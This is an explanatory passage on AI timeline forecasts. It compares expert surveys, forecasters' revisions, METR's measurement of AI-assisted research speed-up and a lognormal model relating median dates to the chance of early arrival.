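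The 2024 drop is easier to attribute to a change in who responded. The average chance of HLMI by 2042 was roughly 41% on the 2023 curve and 50% in the 2024 round. Suppose researchers belong to two camps, one of which puts that chance at 80% and the other at 10%. The average rises from 41% to 50% if the first camp grows from 44% of respondents to 57%, which is possible when the response rate falls by a third. If the camps instead put the chance at 60% and 20%, the first would have to grow from about half of respondents to three quarters, which is much harder to believe. There is no sign that the mix of respondents shifted this way, but a five-year drop is small enough for selection to have produced a good part of it.

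Selection can also hide movement. The survey team's sample has too few researchers from the leading AI companies because, according to Portfolio, these companies publish less and less at the six venues. If more of these insiders, who tend to expect faster progress, drop out of the sample each year, the survey's median will fall by less than the median for the whole field. But there may be too few insiders among the thousands of authors to make much difference.

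### A small poll with a loose definition

The Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026 has nearly all of these problems. The 22.3% who said that AGI already exists were 23 people. Even if Cybernews had drawn its sample at random, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way, so the true share could be anywhere from 14% to 30%. With the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question in 2023, the margin would be two points. But the Cybernews respondents volunteered online, and no formula gives the error which that introduces.

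Its definition of AGI also leaves room for a dispute about words, because it refers to a "wide range" of intellectual tasks. Two people who agree that today's best models write, program and prove theorems as well as a trained person, but do badly at other things, could still fairly disagree about whether AGI exists. By contrast, nobody could fairly say that HLMI exists while people still have to wire houses.

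Answers to other questions in the poll show how loosely some respondents used the terms. Playtech reports that 26.2% thought AI could already improve itself with little human help, a larger share than thought AGI already existed. About six people (5.9%) said that superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human experts) had already arrived. At least 18% of respondents must have said both that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and that it will come early or already exists, though some of them may expect the breakthrough soon. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French news report, 69.6% thought superintelligence needs a breakthrough.

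The poll is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, but it suggests that the term "AGI" has become nearly useless in a survey unless the question specifies a test for it.

### How well do such experts forecast?

A sincere change of belief can still be mistaken. Grace and colleagues point out that AI researchers are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

When experts have been wrong in recent short-term forecasts, they have mostly expected too little progress. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that benchmark results suggested the median expert on its LEAP panel was substantially underestimating progress. Portfolio reports that the public had expected even less progress than the panel's experts in 71% of the forecasts. The median expert expected far less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did.

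The milestone forecasts in the ESPAI surveys have a more mixed record. In 2016 respondents gave a 50% chance that AI could write a good high-school history essay by 2026, and language models were writing passable ones by about the end of 2022. They also expected AI to be able to drive a truck by 2027, but respondents in 2022 and 2023 moved that date later. The tasks that AI managed sooner than forecast were largely done on screens, while those running late were in the physical world, and HLMI requires both kinds of task.

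The largest forecasting error may be in mathematics. Respondents in 2023 did not expect AI to be able to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals until 2045, according to VentureBeat. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites the release in discussing the profession's fears. OpenAI warned that results without a computer-checked proof could contain errors, and journals still have to accept the work. But if top journals accept even a handful of the manuscripts, the 2045 forecast will have been almost two decades too late.

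Longer forecasts have an older and worse reputation. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to the 1950s. More than a third placed it between 15 and 25 years after the prediction. The experts' predictions looked much like the amateurs', and both looked like predictions that had already failed. A date 15 to 25 years away is convenient for forecasters because it is close enough to be exciting but too distant for anyone to hold them to it.

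The latest ESPAI medians, 24 years away in 2023 and 18 in 2024, fall inside this window, which is a reason for suspicion. But the medians in earlier rounds, 45 and 37 years away, don't fit the pattern. Also, if experts always believed AI was twenty years off, their predicted date would move one year later each year, and the ESPAI date has moved earlier.

No one can yet grade the long-range forecasts, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The next few years will provide only limited evidence, because respondents in 2023 gave HLMI just a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. If it has not arrived by then, that would not show that their forecast was wrong.

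AI Impacts sees "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and recommends treating them as rough estimates. It defends the survey by arguing that policy always depends on somebody's guess about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guess of whichever official has to decide. This is a fair defence of using the surveys, but it doesn't support any particular forecast year.

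### The direction and the date

The surveys put the HLMI and FAOL questions to separate random groups, and both groups gave earlier dates in 2023 and again in 2024, which supports the direction of movement since 2022. Grace and colleagues found that chance would rarely produce a difference as large as the 2023 change in the FAOL date among people in the fixed-probabilities group (p = 0.0052). Confusion about the two milestones could explain the movement only if it had changed in the same direction for both. Before 2022, the two dates did not move together.

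Sarma and colleagues also regard the direction as robust, because forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power have shifted to earlier dates too. This agreement is some evidence, but less than three independent sources would provide. Traders, modellers and survey respondents all saw the same products released and read many of the same articles, so if ChatGPT led people to expect too much, it could have misled all three groups.

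The size of the change is harder to determine. Measured from October 2023, the previous year's forecast put HLMI about 36 years away, and the new one put it 24 years away, a third less. If respondents had only concluded that all AI progress would be faster, a task six years away should have moved about two years closer, but the specific tasks moved one year closer on average. Respondents therefore shortened their long-range forecasts by a larger proportion than their short-range ones. They may have decided that language models had removed some of the later obstacles, which would be a reasonable response to ChatGPT. A general change of mood would have had the same effect, because a distant date is easy to revise when no near-term evidence contradicts it.

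The 2023 sample alone gives a date of 2040, 2047, 2057, 2073 or 2116, depending on the question, its form and how the answers are averaged. These dates span 76 years, nearly six times the movement between 2022 and 2023.

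## Why do some forecasters say about 2030 and others mid-century?

A survey median combines answers that people may have given for quite different reasons. Individual forecasters usually explain their reasoning, so their forecasts better show why the dates differ so much. In November 2026 some of them expected AI to take over AI research within about a year, while others expected it to change society over decades, as electricity did. Their dates differ partly because they use different milestones. But those who mean roughly the same thing by human-level AI give different dates mostly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

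### Who expects what

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group uses its own milestones. An **Automated Coder** is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. A **Superhuman AI Researcher** is good enough that the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A **Top-Expert-Dominating AI** (TED-AI) is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

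As of their latest update, on 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all thought the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much before then. They put the chance of a TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

The heads of the big laboratories give dates nearly as early. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away. By May 2026 he was suggesting 2030 or a little sooner, and later that year he said two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. By AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, as Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Anthropic has predicted what it calls "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research considers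 that forecast unlikely to come true in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* OpenAI is working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though that is a target and not a forecast.

Like their staff, these executives have better information than outsiders and more reason for optimism. Hassabis has acknowledged that he intended some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take AI more seriously.

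Metaculus, a website that combines the forecasts of many volunteers, has separate questions for an easier and a harder milestone. In July 2026 its median forecast was August 2028 for the easier one, "weakly general AI", and October 2032 for the harder one, the first general AI system. Sarma and colleagues report that by 2025 the forecast time until such milestones had fallen from fifty years to about five, even for the versions that include robotics.

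The LEAP experts, with their conditional median of 2050, are at the other end, as are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, reject the picture of a highly autonomous superintelligence, and expect the effects to take decades. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as quoted by Alliancy in September 2026. If he is right, the date depends on when somebody finds a different method, and trends in today's models are little help in predicting that.

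| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI alone beats the best human AI researchers without AI | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range | 2028–2029 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 (median) |
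| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 (median) |
| Scott Alexander | 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 (median) |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AI on sale that beats most professionals at non-physical work | 2050 (median, if before 2100) |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | 2025 | Effects throughout the economy and society | Decades |

### Revisions in both directions

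Forecasters who give early dates have changed them several times, sometimes to later ones. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. Many readers took 2027 to be the group's median forecast. The team later added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The median falls after the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates.

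Progress in 2025 then fell short of the fastest scenarios. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had seen good arguments that by August AI might complete eight-hour software tasks half the time, but it did not. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he estimated that the length of task AI could complete had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024. Progress had sped up, but without the very large jumps he had considered possible.

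At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029 and Eli Lifland's was early 2032. In April they moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the change partly to METR's improved set of test tasks and to three newly tested models that continued the fast trend. Both forecasters had also shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Anthropic's Opus 4.6 that he lowered the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need to handle, from three years of human work to one.

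That last change is a judgement about what threshold AI has to reach. On a steady trend, cutting the required length to a third saves log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his rate. So about a third of his revision came from changing a threshold that nobody has observed, and most of the rest came from faster measured progress.

The next update, in August, moved the dates only slightly. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. In October, Kokotajlo still put the chance of superintelligence by 2029 at only about 50%, according to a Turkish news report, Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*.

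METR's November report on Anthropic had a much larger effect, moving Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. The group inferred that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, had given a less than 4% chance of so large an effect by November. The team extended the new data in several simple ways, most of which put the milestone between July 2027 and mid-2028. Most of these methods start from information about the same company, so their agreement is only limited reassurance. The team also acknowledges that it published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors.

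Some people who take such evidence seriously changed their timelines less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks many people were correcting for not having believed what OpenAI and Anthropic were already saying.

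Metaculus's median date for weakly general AI moved later, from April 2027 in August 2025 to August 2028 in July 2026. The time remaining grew from 20 months to 25 during a year in which Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates moved earlier. Someone who followed only one of these forecasts could not have known which way timelines were moving overall. But all these shifts were of one to three years, far too small to close the gap with mid-century forecasts.

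### What counts as arrival

The AI Futures milestones refer to an AI inside the company that built it, while the LEAP milestone refers to a product on sale that most of the panel recognises as AGI. A company could reach an AI Futures milestone without telling the public. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic came from models the company had not released.

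Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty gave a clear answer about whether laboratories would release models that can do AI research. Half of them expected laboratories to keep these models for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. The most common reason given for internal use was that a company would not want to give rivals a tool for catching up. Those who expected a release mostly thought that laboratories would need the revenue.

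Forecasts also differ because some milestones are broader than others. An AI that can design better AI may not be able to run a hospital or argue a case in court. Lifland and colleagues expect these wider abilities to follow quickly, because the automated researchers would build them. Someone who doubts this could consistently accept 2027 for automated AI research and still give 2050 for everything else. The gap between the two dates therefore depends on how quickly a forecaster expects automated research to produce the wider abilities.

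Narayanan and Kapoor measure AI's arrival by what happens in the economy and do not forecast a date for a particular machine. They count electricity as a normal technology, so "normal" allows for an enormous effect. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*. Averaging the two dates would be pointless in any case, since the earlier date is for a capability and the later one is for its consequences.

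### From measured tasks to ordinary work

Much of the case for early dates starts from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. Experts disagree even about this narrow trend. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel when a model would succeed on 80% of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037.

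Going from the 1.5-hour record of April 2026 to eight hours takes log₂(8/1.5) ≈ 2.4 doublings. At the rate Kokotajlo and Lifland used, that would take ten or eleven months, reaching the milestone in early 2027. The median expert either expected the trend to slow sharply or hadn't extended it. This is a disagreement about the next few years, not about definitions or adoption. The preview of Mythos in May supported the faster forecast.

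It is harder to settle whether the tasks resemble real work. Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and an answer that a program can check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that on software engineering (SWE) tasks that are especially easy and cheap to check, AI can now handle jobs about 20 times as long as METR's figures suggest. The author had expected a factor of about four. On randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies, AI can handle jobs only a third to half as long as METR's figures suggest.

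These numbers give some support to both sides. AI is much better at work it can check, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring general ability from a benchmark. But a factor of three is only 1.6 doublings, or six to seven months of progress. If the gap between tests and ordinary company work stays the same size, it delays the date by months rather than decades, and Redwood sees no sign that the gap is growing quickly. Mid-century dates would require some important part of work to fall outside the trend altogether.

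AI may still lack something it needs to reach AGI. Hassabis, despite his early date, thinks it still needs to learn continuously from experience, remember better and reason more consistently. Astral Codex Ten mentions that AI companies may not be able to make up for models' poor memory by giving them notes to read. Alexander also points out that improvement may be harder at the top of the human range than at the bottom, because there are fewer examples to train on. More than half the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. None of this implies a date, since a breakthrough could come next year or in forty years, but it explains how someone can see every benchmark rise and still keep a late forecast.

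For a while, the sceptics also had good evidence that AI's test results were improving faster than its usefulness. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues judged that events were moving about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*. The blog Second Thoughts objected that this figure mostly reflected measures like benchmark scores and data centre construction. Kokotajlo's group itself estimated that the real speed-up AI gave to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted by then. Defenders of the scenario replied that AI companies' revenue had since risen above the prediction, which suggested that customers found AI useful.

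By August the group estimated that overall progress was at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. After METR's November report, the group put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. If METR is right, the strongest evidence that AI's test scores overstated its practical value no longer holds, at least for work inside one AI company.

### Whether AI can keep speeding up AI research

If AI helps to build better AI, progress may accelerate, because each improved system can help more with the next. Progress may also slow down, because researchers find the easy improvements first. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger, and even a modest difference between them matters a great deal.

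Suppose the next doubling of AI's ability takes twelve months. If each doubling after that takes 80% as long as the one before, ten doublings take about four and a half years. If each takes 110% as long, ten doublings take about sixteen years. In the first case, AI speeds up its own improvement so much that any number of doublings would fit within 12/(1 − 0.8) = 60 months, until some physical limit intervenes. In the second, AI still helps, but not enough to offset the growing difficulty of further progress. Alexander calls the question of which case will hold one of the biggest blank spots in his forecast, and thinks the process could either stall for lack of computing power or become extremely fast.

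METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far on the first turn of this loop. Its researchers spent eleven weeks with internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI assistance. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is roughly 0.7, AI assistance alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is consistent with the figure Lifland and colleagues use.

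The estimate is less certain than the headlines implied. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's own doubts include the index's reliance on tasks that are easy to check and the possibility that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make 2026 look faster by comparison. METR saw no sign of a serious obstacle in the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the likely obstacles changed several times during the work.

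Anthropic's redactions add to the doubt. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended them by saying that the details would help others go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. Outside evidence is weaker, and Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a sceptic who looked only at public models could still argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and that the trend is otherwise unchanged.

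Employees' own estimates of their productivity don't help much. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR regards this as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. Individual productivity also isn't the same as company productivity, since a programmer who finishes in an hour may then wait a week for an experiment to run.

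Still, the group's August method shows how large the errors would need to be. It takes the **uplift** *U*, the factor by which AI speeds up coding, and assumes that the excess over 1 doubles every *d* months. The time until the Automated Coder is then

months = d × log₂((U_target − 1) / (U_now − 1))

Kokotajlo's inputs, a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20, give 5 × log₂ 19 ≈ 21 months, or May 2028. An earlier METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought the result was biased downwards because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. Much more sceptical inputs, a present uplift of 1.2 and a doubling time of 10 months, give about 66 months, or early 2032. Reaching the target in 2050 from the same starting point would require a doubling time of about three and a half years. On this model, forecasters who give a mid-century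 date therefore have to expect the growth to stall, because doubting the survey answers is not enough to justify that date.

Among the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed, researchers at the leading laboratories mostly saw a clear path of gradual improvements towards automated AI research, while academics more often saw large obstacles that would require new ideas. Only two people clearly dismissed the possibility that AI could improve itself repeatedly, but 16 interviews contained technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 of them, and data in five.

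The most interesting doubt was about choosing research ideas. Fifteen participants distinguished this from carrying the ideas out, and many of them expected it to be harder to automate. One doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while models tend to learn what is typical. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the rare good idea in advance. METR's result doesn't refute this objection, because people at Anthropic still direct the research. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

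The interviews are more useful for showing why the two groups differ than for measuring how common each view is. The team invited 182 people, found many participants through papers on self-improving AI or through other participants, and finished before any of the evidence from 2026 existed. Laboratory staff said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another. Academics said that talking about an intelligence explosion could make someone in their profession look like a crackpot. Some participants added that believers tend to leave universities for the laboratories. So the staff may be more confident because they know more, or because the laboratories attract people who already believed. METR's report supports the first explanation on the present speed, but not on whether that speed can last.

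### How long adoption takes

The evidence from 2026 on how long a working system takes to come into wide use is mixed. Revenue suggests unusually fast adoption. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

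But companies can spend heavily on AI while working much as they did before. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) argues that people are adopting generative AI in the most normal way imaginable, to the point of being boring. The essay began as remarks to a meeting of historians in November 2026, so its author had seen the past year's progress.

Neither observation settles how quickly a much more capable AI would spread. Programming was probably the easiest large market, because software engineers were already at a computer all day and could check the results. Hospitals and courts have more rules and more to lose from a mistake. But AI that can install itself would spread faster, which is why forecasters who expect AI research to accelerate also tend to expect only a short delay before the resulting AI is widely used.

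### How much of the gap is definition

The AI Futures Project's forecast can be roughly compared with the LEAP experts' forecast because their hardest milestones are so similar. The AI Futures Project's milestone, TED-AI, has to match the top experts at nearly all cognitive work, while the LEAP system has to beat only a 90th-percentile professional. The AI Futures Project gives its more capable system about an even chance of arriving before 2028, yet the LEAP experts' unconditional median for theirs is around 2057, some thirty years later.

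The LEAP definition also requires a public release, a limit on cost and the agreement of a panel, and the AI Futures dates assume that nobody slows development down. Five years seems a fair allowance for these differences and ten a generous one, since Alexander's ten-year median covers the much longer process of getting AI to do half of all knowledge work. On these assumptions, definitions account for between a sixth and a third of the gap, and the remaining twenty years or more come from disagreement about what will happen. Part of the remainder could be due to old information, because the LEAP experts answered six months before METR's report. But that report changed Lifland's forecast by about three years, and an equal change in the experts' forecasts would barely affect the gap.

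Definitions matter far more for forecasts of social and economic effects. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and thinks it will spread at the pace of the personal computer, which Alexander puts at twenty years, would predict that AI transforms most work around 2050. That person could agree with Hassabis about when AGI will arrive and with Narayanan and Kapoor about when it will transform most work. If AGI took ten years to spread, different definitions would explain half of the gap between 2030 and 2050. Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with the AI Futures Project about whether to expect a highly autonomous superintelligence, and shared definitions would not resolve that disagreement.

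Differences in definition do not explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. The clearest example is the AI Futures Project's August update, in which Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model and the same definition of the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo gave the Automated Coder a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030, while Lifland gave it about 50% by then and 90% only by October 2070.

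## How much does a few years' shift in the median change the chance of early arrival?

A shift of a few years in the median changes the chance of early arrival much more when the median is near than when it is distant. On the simple model below, moving the median from 2033 to 2030 raises the chance that human-level AI arrives within five years from 37% to 59%, while moving it from 2063 to 2060 adds about half a percentage point. The chance also depends on how widely forecasters spread their probability across years. Those with a mid-century median may put the chance of arrival in the next five years anywhere from almost zero to one in ten.

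### A model with two numbers

Let *T* be the number of years from the end of 2026 until the chosen milestone arrives. The model assumes that *T* follows a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of *T* follows the familiar bell curve. The chance of arrival within *t* years is then

P(T ≤ t) = Φ(ln(t/m) / s)

Here *m* is the median in years from the end of 2026, so a median of 2033 gives *m* = 7. The **spread**, *s*, measures the forecaster's uncertainty, and ln is the natural logarithm. Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, which is 50% for *x* = 0, about 16% for *x* = −1 and about 2% for *x* = −2.

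A lognormal curve suits AI timelines because most of them have its lopsided shape. With *s* = 1, a forecaster sees roughly a two in three chance of arrival between *m*/2.7 and 2.7 × *m* years from now. For a median of 2033, that range runs from the middle of 2029 to the end of 2045. The value *s* = 1 is illustrative and keeps the arithmetic easy. It is not an estimate of how uncertain anyone is or should be.

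To find the five-year chance for a median of 2033, divide 5 by 7 to get 0.71. The natural logarithm of 0.71 is −0.34, dividing by *s* = 1 changes nothing, and about 37% of the bell curve lies below −0.34. The same steps give the other figures:

| Median | *m* | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4 | 59% | 82% |
| 2033 | 7 | 37% | 64% |
| 2036 | 10 | 24% | 50% |
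| 2060 | 34 | 3% | 11% |

Moving the median from 2036 to 2033 raises the chance of arrival within five years by 12 percentage points, and moving it from 2033 to 2030 adds another 22. Moving it from 2063 to 2060 raises that chance only from 2.3% to 2.8%.

### Three years out of seven, or out of thirty-seven

The formula depends only on the ratio *t/m*, so the chance of arrival within five years when the median is seven years away equals the chance within 25 years when it is 35 years away. A shift in the median therefore has to be judged relative to the time remaining before the median date. Moving the median from 2033 to 2030 removes 43% of that time, while moving it from 2063 to 2060 removes 8%.

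Cutting the time remaining until a median of 2060 by 43% would bring the median to about 2046. That would triple the chance of arrival within five years, from 3% to 9%, but the gain of six percentage points is smaller than the 22 points for the nearer median. This is because the next five years fall in the thin tail of the distant forecast's bell curve, where shifting the curve adds little probability.

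Moving the median one year earlier adds about six percentage points to the chance of arrival within five years if the median was 2033, but only 0.2 points if it was 2060. The first increase is about thirty times the second because two effects multiply. The year is a larger share of the time remaining, which contributes a factor of five, and the shape of the curve contributes a factor of six.

The thirteen-year drop in the HLMI median in 2023 fits this pattern. Counted in whole years from 2023, the median went from 37 years away to 24, and the 10% year went from six years away to four. Both are cuts of about a third, so respondents may have shortened their forecasts by a single proportion, which takes more years off the median than off the 10% year. However, the years are rounded, and rounding affects the proportional cut in the 10% year much more.

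### How much depends on the spread

Changing *s* shows which of these results depend on the illustration. The table gives the chance of arrival within five years:

| Median | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 1 | *s* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 67% | 59% | 56% |
| 2033 | 25% | 37% | 41% |
| 2036 | 8% | 24% | 32% |
| 2060 | Under 0.01% | 3% | 10% |

For every spread used, a three-year shift raises the chance of early arrival more when the median is near than when it is distant. Moving the median from 2033 to 2030 adds 42, 22 or 15 percentage points, depending on the spread, while moving it from 2063 to 2060 adds at most one.

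For a 2060 median, the chance of arrival in the next five years depends far more on *s*. It is almost zero if *s* = 0.5 but one in ten if *s* = 1.5. Greater uncertainty raises the five-year chance whenever the median is more than five years away. For a 2030 median, it lowers the chance because more of the probability falls in later years.

Suppose a government decides to treat AI as urgent once the chance of arrival within five years reaches 10%. With *s* = 0.5, it would not act until the median fell to about 2036. With *s* = 1, it would act at a median of about 2044, and with *s* = 1.5, at about 2060. A minister who knows only the median therefore cannot tell whether the chance has already passed 10% or whether the median would have to fall by decades first.

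### What spread do real forecasts have?

Any forecast that gives a 10% year as well as a median implies a value for the spread, *s*. Since 10% of a bell curve lies more than 1.28 standard deviations below its mean, *s* is ln(*m*/*t*₁₀)/1.28, where *m* and *t*₁₀ are the number of years from the day of the forecast to the median and the 10% date. The 90% year gives a second value of *s*, which would equal the first if the forecast were exactly lognormal.

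The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* gave a 10% chance of arrival by 2034, a median of 2060 and a 90% chance by 2107. In the 2023 ESPAI round, Grace and colleagues found a 10% chance by 2027 and a median of 2047. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave his own forecast for transformative AI and discussed Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

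| Forecast | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | *s* from the early side | *s* from the late side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019 | 15 | 41 | 88 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| ESPAI, 2022 | 7 | 37 | – | 1.3 | – |
| ESPAI, 2023 | 4 | 24 | – | 1.4 | – |
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | 1 | 4 | 25 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Ord, March 2026 | 3 | 12 | 100 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The early-side values of *s* range from 0.8 to 1.4, so *s* = 1 is a reasonable illustration, though no single value fits everyone. The late sides mostly extend later than a lognormal curve with the same early side would, but this matters little for the chance of early arrival. With *m* = 12 and *s* = 1.1, the model gives about a 21% chance of arrival within five years, and Ord estimates about one in five.

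The 2019 and 2022 surveys have the same median, 2060, but their 10% years are 2034 and 2029. The 2022 respondents therefore saw the same chance of arrival within seven years that the 2019 respondents saw within fifteen. This does not show that researchers had become more worried about early arrival. The 2019 survey used an easier milestone, which should have made its early dates earlier, but it also combined answers differently. Its team described each respondent's curve by two numbers and took the median of each number, while AI Impacts averaged the probabilities in 2022. The 2019 team found that its method produced a steeper curve than averaging did, with less probability at both ends but nearly the same median.

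Averaging forecasts also obscures differences between very small probabilities. In an example from Adamczewski, two people give chances of 1% and 10%, which average 5.5%. If the more doubtful person lowers her estimate to 0.1%, the average falls only to 5.05%. Another method, which multiplies the two odds and takes the square root, gives 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. This method gives more weight to the doubter's confidence, which is right only if she has good grounds for it.

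The wording of the question adds more doubt. Among the researchers whom the 2019 team surveyed twice, those asked for the year when the chance of HLMI would reach 10% typically gave one twenty years away. Those asked for the chance within twenty years typically said 4%, and for ten years they said 1%. These subgroups had only 27 and 22 members, but the results suggest that a survey's early-arrival probability is even less reliable than its median, although governments often need it more.

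### Bringing an old forecast up to date

The survey figures count from the year of each survey, so they do not directly give the chance for the next five years. The 2019 curve reached 1.2% by 2025, 5% by 2030 and 10.8% by 2035. If a respondent has kept this forecast and has since learned only that the milestone has not yet arrived, she has to discard the 2% or 3% she gave to dates now past and scale up the rest to total 100%.

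She would then give about a 5% chance of arrival by the end of 2031, with a median of about 2061. The model with *s* = 1 gives 3% for nearly the same median. Her spread, measured from today, would have grown from 0.8 to just over 1, because the seven years that have passed shorten the time to her 10% year by a much larger proportion than the time to her median. A 2060 forecast therefore becomes relatively broader as it ages, even if the forecaster never reconsiders it.

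The 2023 ESPAI forecast gives a higher chance of early arrival. It puts the chance of HLMI at 10% by 2027, and Adamczewski's rerun of the original method puts it at 20% by 2031. A respondent who saw 2027 end without HLMI would give about 11% to the next four years (the 10% between those dates divided by the remaining 90%). Based on these surveys, even people who expected human-level AI around mid-century had reason to give it roughly a 5% to 11% chance of arriving by the early 2030s.

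### How a late median and an early chance fit together

A forecaster may have a late median and still see a serious chance of early arrival because she is unsure what kind of problem building human-level AI is. Suppose she gives a 20% chance that today's methods are enough and an 80% chance that it takes some new idea. Her median is five years away if today's methods are enough and forty years away if they are not. In each case she is fairly sure of the timing, with *s* = 0.5.

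Her overall median is about 2060, but she gives a 10% chance of arrival within five years, which is half of the 20% she assigns to today's methods. A single lognormal curve with the same median and *s* = 0.5 would put that chance below 0.01%, so nearly all of it comes from her uncertainty about which case is true.

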